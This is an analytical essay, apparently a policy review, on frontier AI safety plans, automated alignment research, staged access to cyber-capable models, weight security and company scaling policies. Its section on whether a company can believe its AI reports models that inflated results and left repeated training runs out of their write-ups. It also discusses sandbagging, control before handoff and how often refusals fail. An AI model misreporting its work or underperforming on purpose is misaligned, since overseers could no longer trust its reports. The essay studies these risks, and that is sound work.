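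| *The Checklist* | Not fixed | When safeguards are inadequate, and before broadly superhuman AI unless alignment is solved | Safety research done largely by AI | Democratic institutions take the big decisions |
| *What AI companies should do* | 5–10 years, with government help | After AGI, before wildly superintelligent AI | AI that people can safely defer to | Handoff |
| *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* | A few months | At some point after AI triples the speed of software research | AI-assisted safety work, prepared in advance | Handoff, a coordinated pause or giving up the race |
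| *AI 2040* roadmap | 1–12 months | When AI is just capable enough for handoff | Trustworthy AI researchers, with some lead left over | Handoff, or another exit if alignment looks too hard |

As the assumed lead gets shorter, the plans require less certainty before people give up control. Bowman wanted a complete solution first. The roadmap would let people hand off to AI that is good enough to finish the work, even though they may not know how large the remaining risk is. None of the five plans binds a company to do anything.

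### Dickens's objection to plans with many steps

Dickens criticizes plans like these more generally in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*. He calls them "depth-first" because each step depends on some condition being true, and the plan fails if any one of them is false.

His example is Google DeepMind's 2025 plan by Shah and colleagues, which he considered the best from any leading company. He counts eight conditions:

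1. AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without large jumps.
2. There is enough time to develop safeguards after new abilities appear.
3. Somebody can tell which level of ability is dangerous.
4. Tests reveal dangerous abilities where they exist.
5. Developers can align the AI that helps with alignment research, or its misalignment is easy to spot, or it can help without being aligned.
6. Google spends enough computing power on alignment instead of something more profitable.
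7. AI that is useful enough for this research is not itself an existential threat.
8. The alignment problem is one that AI short of superintelligence can solve.

If the eight conditions were independent and each had a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them held would be only 43 percent. Dickens would add alternatives that rely on different conditions. The fifth item already does this, because only one of its three possibilities has to hold. If each had a 50 percent chance and they were independent, the chance that at least one held would be 87.5 percent.

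In practice, the conditions are correlated. Slow, predictable progress, for example, would make several of them more likely. The chance that all eight hold is therefore higher than multiplying their individual probabilities would suggest, but alternatives also help less because they tend to fail together.

The same objection applies to the *AI 2040* roadmap, which needs five things to go right: the company's leaders have to agree to pause, the lead has to last, control has to work until the handoff, tests have to show whether the AI is trustworthy, and the AI has to manage what comes afterward. If each had an independent 80 percent chance, all five would go right about a third of the time. A failure would not always end in takeover, since the AI might be aligned anyway, but the result is close to the roadmap's own pessimistic forecast.

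The roadmap does have some breadth. Control and the prevention of scheming are separate defenses, so one can succeed where the other fails. If its main safety tests don't work, the roadmap recommends methods that researchers have strong independent reasons to trust. Clymer's three endings also provide breadth in the choice between whole strategies, the level Dickens considers most important. But all three require leaders who will slow down, give up control or give up the race, so they would all fail at a company whose leaders refused to do any of these.

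One reader asked Dickens what a breadth-first plan could be. The reader argued that humanity has to build a chain of AI systems in which each one reliably aligns its successor, unless progress is so sudden that no plan would work. The objection has some merit, because a company that adds checks at every link still depends on the whole chain. But it doesn't apply to a halt in AI development, and Dickens names Barnett and Scher's report, which favors a halt, as the broadest plan yet published.

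Anthropic has proposed auditing a model with many imperfect methods at once. If its researchers found signs of misalignment, they would rewind part of the training and try again. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and explain as well as they could why alignment seemed out of reach. Using many methods reduces the dependence on any one test, but a company with a three-month lead has time for only a few attempts.

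Another reader suggested adding measures that take little effort and don't interfere with anything else, such as training models on stories in which AI behaves well. The reader doubted that this would do much on its own, but thought that many such measures together might.

Dickens wants companies to publish what they will do if a step in their main plan fails, and governments to require plans for a range of scenarios, including different speeds of AI progress. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, had already complained in *What's the short timeline plan?* about the lack of detailed public plans. When he wrote it, he thought AI could plausibly replace a leading company's top researchers by 2027.

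## Can a company rely on its own AI to do the safety work?

Clymer's plan and the *AI 2040* roadmap both need AI to produce a lot of safety research within a few months. OpenAI adopted an early version of this idea in 2023, when it set up a "Superalignment" team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever and gave it four years to solve alignment for superintelligent AI. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team planned to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

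### The argument and its conditions

The argument has three steps:

1. The company builds an AI that is about as good at alignment research as a human expert. This should be easier to align than a superhuman system, because people can still follow most of what it does.
2. The company runs many copies at high speed. A thousand copies working at 20 times human speed would put in more than 3,000 researcher-years in two months. The useful amount would be much smaller, since experiments take time and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.
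3. The copies work out how to align a somewhat more capable system, which helps to align the one after it. People never have to align a superintelligence directly.

For this to work, three things must be true of the AI:

- It is good at research whose results are hard to check. Nobody can yet run an experiment to find out how a vastly superhuman system will behave.
- It does not mislead people or deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging.
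- It speeds up safety work at least as much as capability work. Otherwise, more capable systems arrive before anyone has found a way to align them.

### Research with a clear score

AI does best when a computer can score the result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they write code. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a second AI, the same in every run, programs it and reports the results. This repeats until the model has used 40 hours of computing time on a single AI chip or five days have passed. The eight tasks cover subjects such as choosing training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts.

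Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task. To reach the same score, the experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, mostly in pay. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

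None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. The human submissions contained none either, so this may be due more to the tasks being short than to a weakness of AI.

Hiding the scoring method made a bigger difference. On four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times. The drop is not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison favors the experts, who could see their scores. Still, much alignment research resembles the tasks with hidden scoring, because no formula can score how well an AI's values will hold up in a new situation.

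Some alignment research has a clear score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI agents beat human experts at using a weaker model to train a stronger one. The weaker model stands in for people who have to supervise AI more capable than themselves.

### Inventing methods and answering open questions

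*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a harder test, in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method and gave each 3,000 hours of chip time. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that method, an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the published method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models had probably seen the paper during training, but they did not fully match its results either.

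This is one task, and Epoch AI picked a human method that had already succeeded. Many human researchers given the same assignment might also have failed.

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was how to control the personas that language models adopt, a subject close to alignment. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional chip time for each question. They did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the researchers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

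The agents failed mainly because of poor judgment. The one studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them.

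AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of rethinking the work. This suggests that AI may be better at criticizing research than at doing it. Kirgis and colleagues could not confirm this, because the reviewers never saw a good paper and might have rejected one too.

### Judging safety research

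*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models directly on safety research. Each model picked the better of two research proposals, and experienced safety researchers provided the right answers. Over 92 pairs, the paper estimates that another researcher would agree with those answers 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50. The margin of error is about 10 points, so even the best model may be no better than chance.

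The human figures are also discouraging. The researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time before they discussed the proposals. Agreement reached 77 percent only after they talked through their differences and Baig and colleagues dropped close calls and kept the judgments the researchers felt strongly about. A company will find it hard to train an AI to recognize good safety research if its own experts disagree about what that is. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators was unsure whether training a model on one such benchmark would help it on others, and suspected that models would already be much stronger if this were easy.

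Models have a similar weakness outside safety research. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models read research published up to 2025 and propose next steps, then compared the proposals with what people published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. This measure penalizes good ideas that nobody else had, so it may understate the models' ability.

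### Can the company believe its AI?

In Epoch AI's test, both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by luck, and their transcripts show that both recognized this. GPT-5.6 Sol left the repeats out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. In either case, people would have to check all of the AI's research, which would take up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

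Two of the other studies found better behavior. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented data, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the newest models' instructions to discourage cheating, and an AI auditor found none in those models' final submissions. Honesty may therefore depend partly on the task and the instructions, which a company can control.

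Sandbagging is harder to rule out. If a model reports no flaw in a flawed safety method, the company cannot tell from the report whether the model missed the flaw or deliberately left it out. Barak's observation that models generally do not pursue hidden goals is reassuring about today's systems, but the plan also depends on future ones.

### Would safety research keep up?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. As eWeek pointed out in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, this figure measures how long the agents run, not how much they achieve. It comes to about 25 hours of running time per human workday, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, described it as more than three days of research output. People still had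 to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic to try to measure AI's effect on progress itself. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80 percent of the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimated speedup falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

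Neither figure measures how much faster safety research is going. Safety research may be gaining less, because current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others, as Pachocki (2026) acknowledges in *An Alien Mind*.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that AI makes the easily checked part of research ten times as fast and does not help with the rest. If 90 percent of capability work is easy to check, capability work goes 5.3 times as fast overall. If only half of safety work is, it goes 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI could only double its speed. A two-month pause would then produce less than four months' worth of safety research, proportionally far less than the six years' worth that Clymer hoped to get from eight months. The company could do better by moving the people whom AI replaces to the work that is hard to check.

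If a company pauses its own capability research, AI's effect on such research matters mainly before the pause and at rivals that continue. OpenAI wrote that it cannot assume safety progress will keep pace.

### Pachocki's case for automated alignment researchers

Pachocki thinks the central difficulty in alignment is generalization, meaning whether a model trained to behave well in familiar situations will also behave well in new ones. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of this, and he thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI. He also argues that safety advances have tended to come from capability work. For example, developers could monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions only after they had built models that reason in words.

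He expects AI research to become increasingly automated if development continues on its present path. He therefore wants developers not only to slow down but also to aim that research at alignment, build safety cases for each more capable system and keep people involved.

The obvious objection is that the company would be using a system nobody understands to work out how that system works. Pachocki's own evidence supports this objection. He reports that monitoring a model's reasoning, OpenAI's main way of checking how its training has generalized, is becoming less dependable.

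The reply goes too far as a general rule, though, because people can rerun an experiment or check a proof without understanding the system that produced it. It is more convincing against the theory of generalization that Pachocki hopes for. Researchers could test such a theory on today's models, but they would have to trust it for more capable models in situations they could not test. If the AI that wrote the theory were misaligned, an error would be most dangerous in those situations.

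Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*, adds that an automated alignment researcher looks very similar to an AI that can improve itself, so a company that builds such a researcher has largely built a self-improving AI. How the company uses the system depends on how its managers divide the computing power, so Dickens's doubt that they would give much of it to alignment applies here too.

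On the 2026 evidence, a company can rely on AI for much of the labor in safety research, as long as people choose the questions and judge the answers. Plans that need AI to take over those two jobs depend on progress that these tests have not yet shown.

### What would settle the question?

The newest models may already do better, since these studies came out before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Abilities relevant to AI research are rising quickly and becoming harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A company could test each of the plan's three conditions:

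- For research that is hard to check, it could repeat the Kirgis study with about 20 unpublished alignment papers and graders who don't know whether a person or an AI wrote each submission. The AI would pass if its papers did about as well as the experts'.
- For honesty, auditors could compare the AI's write-ups with complete records of its work. If they found nothing misleading in 300 randomly chosen write-ups, they could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below about 1 percent. Researchers could also plant known flaws in safety methods and see whether the AI reports them.
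- For speed, the company could give AI help to randomly chosen safety and capability projects, then publish how much faster each kind went.

If efficiency on scored tasks keeps doubling through 2027 while models still do little better than chance on safety proposals, a company should stop counting on this plan and seek a much longer pause.

Passing these tests would support using AI to align the next generation of models. The tests would be less useful for later generations, because people may no longer be able to grade the research. Even then, before training a more capable model, the company could have its AI predict how that model will behave in untried situations, and then compare the predictions with the results of secure tests. If the predictions were often wrong, the company would have good reason to stop there.

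## Who should get access to a dangerous model, and when?

A company that pauses before training its next model still has to decide who may use its current one. This decision affects the risk of misuse more than any other. A developer seldom knows what a customer intends, but it can measure what its model can do, and it knows whether it could withdraw the model later. In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers use the same skill to find flaws, so the developer has to judge which of them will make better use of the model, and how soon.

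### Five degrees of access

The choices run from keeping a model inside the company to publishing its weights. The table gives the likely effects of each choice in cybersecurity, first if no rival has published the weights of a similarly capable model, and then if one has.

| Choice | Who gains | After a rival's open release |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it internal | Neither side gains much, though the company can repair its own systems and report flaws it finds | Attackers have the ability, and outside defenders still lack the company's model |
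| Give it to vetted defenders first | Defenders, if they can repair what they find | The head start is over, and excluding other defenders is harder to justify |
| Release it with refusals and account monitoring | Mostly defenders, though some attackers get help and some honest work meets refusals | Determined attackers can switch to the rival's model |
| Release it generally, without special limits | Both, and whoever acts faster gains first | It adds little harm unless the company's model is stronger or easier to use |
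| Publish the weights | Both, permanently | It adds little harm unless the company's model is stronger |

The last step, publishing the model's weights, is the only one that can't be reversed. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards, close accounts and withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a company permanently gives up all of these options when it publishes the weights. AISI also lists benefits for users, who can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work and rely on a version that no company can change or withdraw.

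A company has good reason to widen access in stages. If it starts with too little, it can expand access the next month, though defenders will have to wait a little longer. It may not discover that it gave too much access until people have been harmed.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to defenders first. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), it was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself, and Anthropic expected many other models to gain the same ability. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page description of the model without putting it on sale, which the company had never done before.

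At first, about 50 organizations got access through Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing flaws in important software. They had found more than 10,000 flaws by June, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026).

An outside test supported Anthropic's caution. AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on the network of a small, weakly defended company, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had completed it, and the next best averaged 16 steps.

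Anthropic then widened access in stages. In October it merged Glasswing with its program for verified security professionals and created three tiers of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The split between Fable and Mythos followed in November.

Vetting tends to favor large technology companies, which are easy to check and have staff who can use the model right away. Volunteers who maintain widely used free software and hospitals in poor countries are harder to check, but attackers can reach them too. A developer that chooses who gets access also decides whose systems become safer first, which is a lot of power for a private company.

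### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The value of giving defenders a head start depends on how much they repair before it ends. The security firm VulnCheck has tracked Anthropic's public ledger of flaws since the spring. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted 37,966 findings by November 2. The ledger listed 7,349 of them and marked 217 as fixed. Between September 8 and November 2, the number of findings rose by almost 12,000, while the number of fixes rose by 15.

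According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), 5,276 of the listed findings remained after duplicates and withdrawn reports were removed. Software maintainers had received 4,866 of these but not fixed them, according to the ledger, and Anthropic had yet to report another 193.

The figure of 217 understates repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the count against Anthropic's dashboard and found 629 flaws that maintainers had published fixes for, whether or not they had replied to the report. That is 12 percent of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported, not 4 percent. Neither number includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft found and quietly repaired in their own products, where the program may have done the most good. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

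The ledger is also unfair to maintainers because more than half of the unfixed entries appeared after September 8, which may have left many of them less than two months to respond. But even on the reading more favorable to maintainers, defenders had repaired only about one in eight of the reported open-source flaws seven months after the program began.

People are the bottleneck, first at Anthropic and then among the maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that six months of scanning had produced more than 29,000 candidate flaws and staff had reviewed about 6,000. At that pace, reviewing the other 23,000 would take almost two more years.

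Skipping the review moves the work to maintainers, who have less time for it. Anthropic now sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports, confirmed six minor flaws and had yet to judge nine when VulnCheck wrote. By contrast, outside security firms judged 94 percent of the 6,376 findings they checked to be valid, although that figure counts duplicates as valid. Cornelißen, whose much smaller scanning project checks every flaw before reporting it, says maintainers have fixed 80 percent of its 120 findings.

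Suppose, for illustration, that defenders have a five-month head start before attackers get a comparable model, and that they repair 2 percent of the remaining flaws each month. They would repair about 10 percent of the flaws in that time. Doubling either the head start or the pace of repair would raise this to about 18 percent. At 20 percent a month, they would repair about two-thirds of the flaws in the original five months. Rivals largely determine how long the head start lasts, but a company can speed up repairs by paying for reviewers, writing fixes itself and funding maintainers.

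Anthropic is also shortening the time it keeps individual flaws secret. It tells a maintainer about a flaw privately and later publishes it, even if nobody has fixed it, so that users know of the danger. From January 2027 it will wait 30 days before publishing serious flaws and 45 days before publishing others, instead of 90. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two to 1,670 in eight weeks, which fits this explanation.

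The change is reasonable, but it puts more pressure on the slowest part of the process. Anthropic itself had let some serious reports pass the 90-day limit without publishing them. It promises to send a fix with each report where it can and to agree on longer deadlines for systems such as critical infrastructure.

### When a rival publishes the weights

Glasswing's head start lasted about five months. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the model from Epoch AI's Firefox experiment. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues found that its refusals failed 64 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the simulated test. The ledger showed 202 fixes at the time.

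AISI had warned that the window would be short. In its summer tests, the best open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months in 2025. AISI did not yet know whether open models would also reproduce Mythos Preview's jump, but GLM-5.3 came close soon afterward.

According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out in October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does weaken the most alarming predictions of attacks, but a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

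VulnCheck makes a similar argument about Glasswing. Of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, it knows of only two that attackers have exploited. This could be because the flaws were never very useful to attackers or because defenders repaired the useful ones in time, and the count alone doesn't show which.

### What the Astra test adds

OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public in November with refusals and other safeguards, although it had rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity. That rating, which had already slowed Astra's development, is for models that can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

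AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes what the models can do with those safeguards turned off. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. It follows many practices that experts recommend, and nobody deliberately left a way in.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
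| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Eight months earlier, the best model had finished a much easier test in less than a third of its attempts.

The result has limits that matter for decisions about access. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have detected the intrusion and stopped it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation that used real software and hardware, found that the earlier Astra model succeeded on 39 percent of hard challenges but on none in the hardest class.

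Turning off the safeguards makes sense when the aim is to estimate what a thief could do with the model, or what a future open-weight model could do. It doesn't measure how well the public version resists misuse. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's own testing, Astra declined 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. With so many users, the remaining 8.5 percent still leaves work for account monitoring. A company that relies on safeguards for a public release needs the second of Shah and colleagues' safety cases, in which well-equipped testers fail to break the safeguards.

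The test also gives defenders a rough deadline. If open-weight models keep trailing by four to seven months, one of them will match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. OpenAI's refusals will not protect anyone from that model. Until then, organizations can use the closed models to look for weaknesses in their own networks, if the models don't refuse. Programs that relax the safeguards for verified professionals are meant to make this possible.

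### Why biology needs longer restrictions

Software defenders can sometimes write a fix in hours and send it to millions of computers within days. Biological defense is much slower. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, but no country authorized a fully tested vaccine until that December. Producing and distributing billions of doses took much longer. A five-month head start would have ended before the vaccine was ready, even though the effort was exceptionally fast and the virus was known. Defenders who don't know which disease to expect have to prepare general protections, such as better ventilation, early detection of outbreaks and stocks of protective equipment.

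Biological attacks require practical skill as well as the materials and equipment that Barak mentioned. These obstacles make attempts rarer than in cybersecurity, but one successful attack could do far more harm.

Restricting dangerous knowledge also hinders fewer honest users in biology than in cybersecurity. Security staff need to know how attacks work to test ordinary systems, while very few biologists need help with the most dangerous procedures. A company can therefore refuse more requests in biology, and for longer. Vetted access still makes sense for researchers who work on vaccines and detection.

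Publishing weights is correspondingly harder to justify. One possible compromise is to remove dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026, AISI found that this worked for open-weight protein models and left their other abilities largely intact. But the protection did not necessarily survive further training, and by then nobody can withdraw the model.

### A stolen model ends both the safeguards and the lead

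Every access option except publishing the weights depends on the company keeping control of them. A thief who copies the weights can use the model without account monitoring, and the company can no longer maintain the model's refusals. If the thief is a rival developer with enough computing power, the company also loses its lead in that generation of models.

Theft of a model's weights is worse than open release in one respect. When a company publishes the weights, defenders get the model too, and they know that attackers have it. After a theft, only the thief gains access, and the company may not notice.

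The standard scale for this problem comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at the research organization RAND. It has five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Rough resources of such an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
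| 3 | Crime syndicates and company insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Bowman and Greenblatt disagreed about how soon a company needs to move from level 4 to level 5. The attacker budgets are now the weakest part of the scale, because Nevo and colleagues wrote it before a model could break into a hardened test network for $168. If AI does more of an attacker's work, ten people with $1 million may be able to do what once took 100 people and $10 million, and a company that has stayed at the same level since 2024 has become less secure.

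Level 5 slows research because it changes how everyone works. Nevo and colleagues recommend completely isolated networks for training and research, and special hardware that lets people use a model without handling its weights. Researchers lose ordinary internet tools and have to wait for approvals. *What AI companies should do* proposes accepting a slowdown of up to 75 percent, but even a 25 percent slowdown over a year would set a company back three months, enough to erase a typical lead in late 2026. A company should therefore build and test the strictest protections early, but impose the most disruptive ones only when a stolen model would be dangerous enough to justify the delay.

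Strict security also limits how many people can use the model. RAND recommends physical limits on how much data can leave the site where the weights are stored. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and the company lets 10 gigabytes out each day. Copying them would take at least 100 days, which gives guards time to notice. But a million users who each receive 10 kilobytes of text a day would use up the allowance. A billion users would need 10 terabytes a day, ten times the size of the model. This protection suits a model that only staff and a few vetted partners use, but it is much weaker for a mass-market product.

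If misuse were the only concern, a developer would need to keep a model's weights secret only until a comparable open-weight model appeared. If that took five months, a thief who stole the closed model would gain five months over criminals who waited for the free one. But a rival that steals each new generation never falls behind, so protecting the developer's lead requires continued secrecy.

### The case for resilience

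Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restricting access should not be the main defense. They favor resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks whichever model the attacker uses. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did.

They first argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish an advertisement from a fraud. An email service is better placed to stop fraud because it has data on the sender, the number of copies sent and where the links lead. They also argue that limiting who has powerful AI works only if every capable developer cooperates, which becomes harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. Such limits also concentrate power in a few companies and make everybody depend on those companies' safeguards.

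GLM-5.3 is strong evidence for the point about cooperation. Anthropic's restraint limited access for about five months, until Z.ai, which had not made the same choice, released GLM-5.3. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants more American open models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei urges caution. Both men have money at stake, since open models create customers for Nvidia's chips and compete with Anthropic's Claude.

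The best reply is that resilience takes time, and restricting access is one way to get it. Glasswing was a resilience program that used a period of limited access to repair software before attackers had a similar tool. The ledger suggests that defenders would have been worse off without that period, since they repaired so little even with it. A slow spread of AI through the economy would make this problem worse, because hospitals, for example, have to test an update before they install it, while a criminal can try a new model the day it appears.

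Resilience is also a weaker strategy where one failure is catastrophic. A bank can survive a thousand small frauds and learn from each, but nobody would choose to learn about engineered pandemics by letting them happen. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience is least convincing for risks of this kind.

In cybersecurity, however, they are right that most of the effort should go into fixing flaws. Refusals and vetting can delay attackers by a few months, but Anthropic's experience suggests that most of that time will be wasted unless somebody pays for repairs. A leading developer could base the length of a restricted release on the progress of those repairs. It would publish the share of serious reported flaws that maintainers have fixed, widen access as that share rises, and open the model to all verified defenders as soon as a comparable open-weight model is released.

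## What do companies' published safety rules require them to do?

A company can judge each new model as it arrives, or it can publish rules in advance for when it will hold a model back. The advantage of publishing early is that the company sets the rules before it has a finished model to sell. Examples of such rules are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

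### How a threshold rule works

A company defines a dangerous capability and tests its models for it. It promises to put certain safeguards in place before releasing a model that has the capability, or in some cases before developing the model further.

OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons is typical. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Staff first run automated tests with pass marks set beforehand. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for slower studies such as laboratory trials. If the panel concludes that the model has reached the "High" level, staff write another report on how the harm could happen and how well the safeguards work. The panel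 then recommends whether to release the model, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

The tests are the weakest part of these rules. OpenAI treats any test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find ways to get better work out of the same model. High scores are also hard to interpret. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of its quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

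Both companies have applied safeguards when they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. This is sensible for their own models, but Anthropic found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

### The three sets of rules compared

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) |
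|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, and misalignment in a tentative form |
| What triggers a halt | No threshold does so by itself; Anthropic promises delays in two situations that depend on rivals | High: no release without sufficient safeguards. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate ones | A critical capability level: no general release until the company approves a safety case |
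| Does internal use count? | Yes, in risk reports, if a model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones | Yes at Critical, and at High for large-scale internal use of models with cyberattack skills | Yes, for large-scale use of models that can automate AI research |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, with a board committee overseeing it | Internal councils |
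| Who checks | An outside reviewer in limited cases, and a yearly outside check of procedure | Outside testers, where OpenAI thinks it necessary and feasible | Outside experts, where the company thinks it appropriate |

OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework its foundation in May, and later that year added safety cases and new rules for training.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for cyberattacks, even though the company's best-known act of caution that year, giving Mythos Preview to defenders first, concerned that danger.

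The strictest consequence comes at OpenAI's Critical level, where development stops, but only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself writes. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and released it in November with safeguards.

The thresholds for automated research are also hard to compare. OpenAI's Critical level requires either an AI researcher better than any human or several months in which each new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic would therefore probably notice an acceleration earlier, but OpenAI promises to do more in response.

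### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

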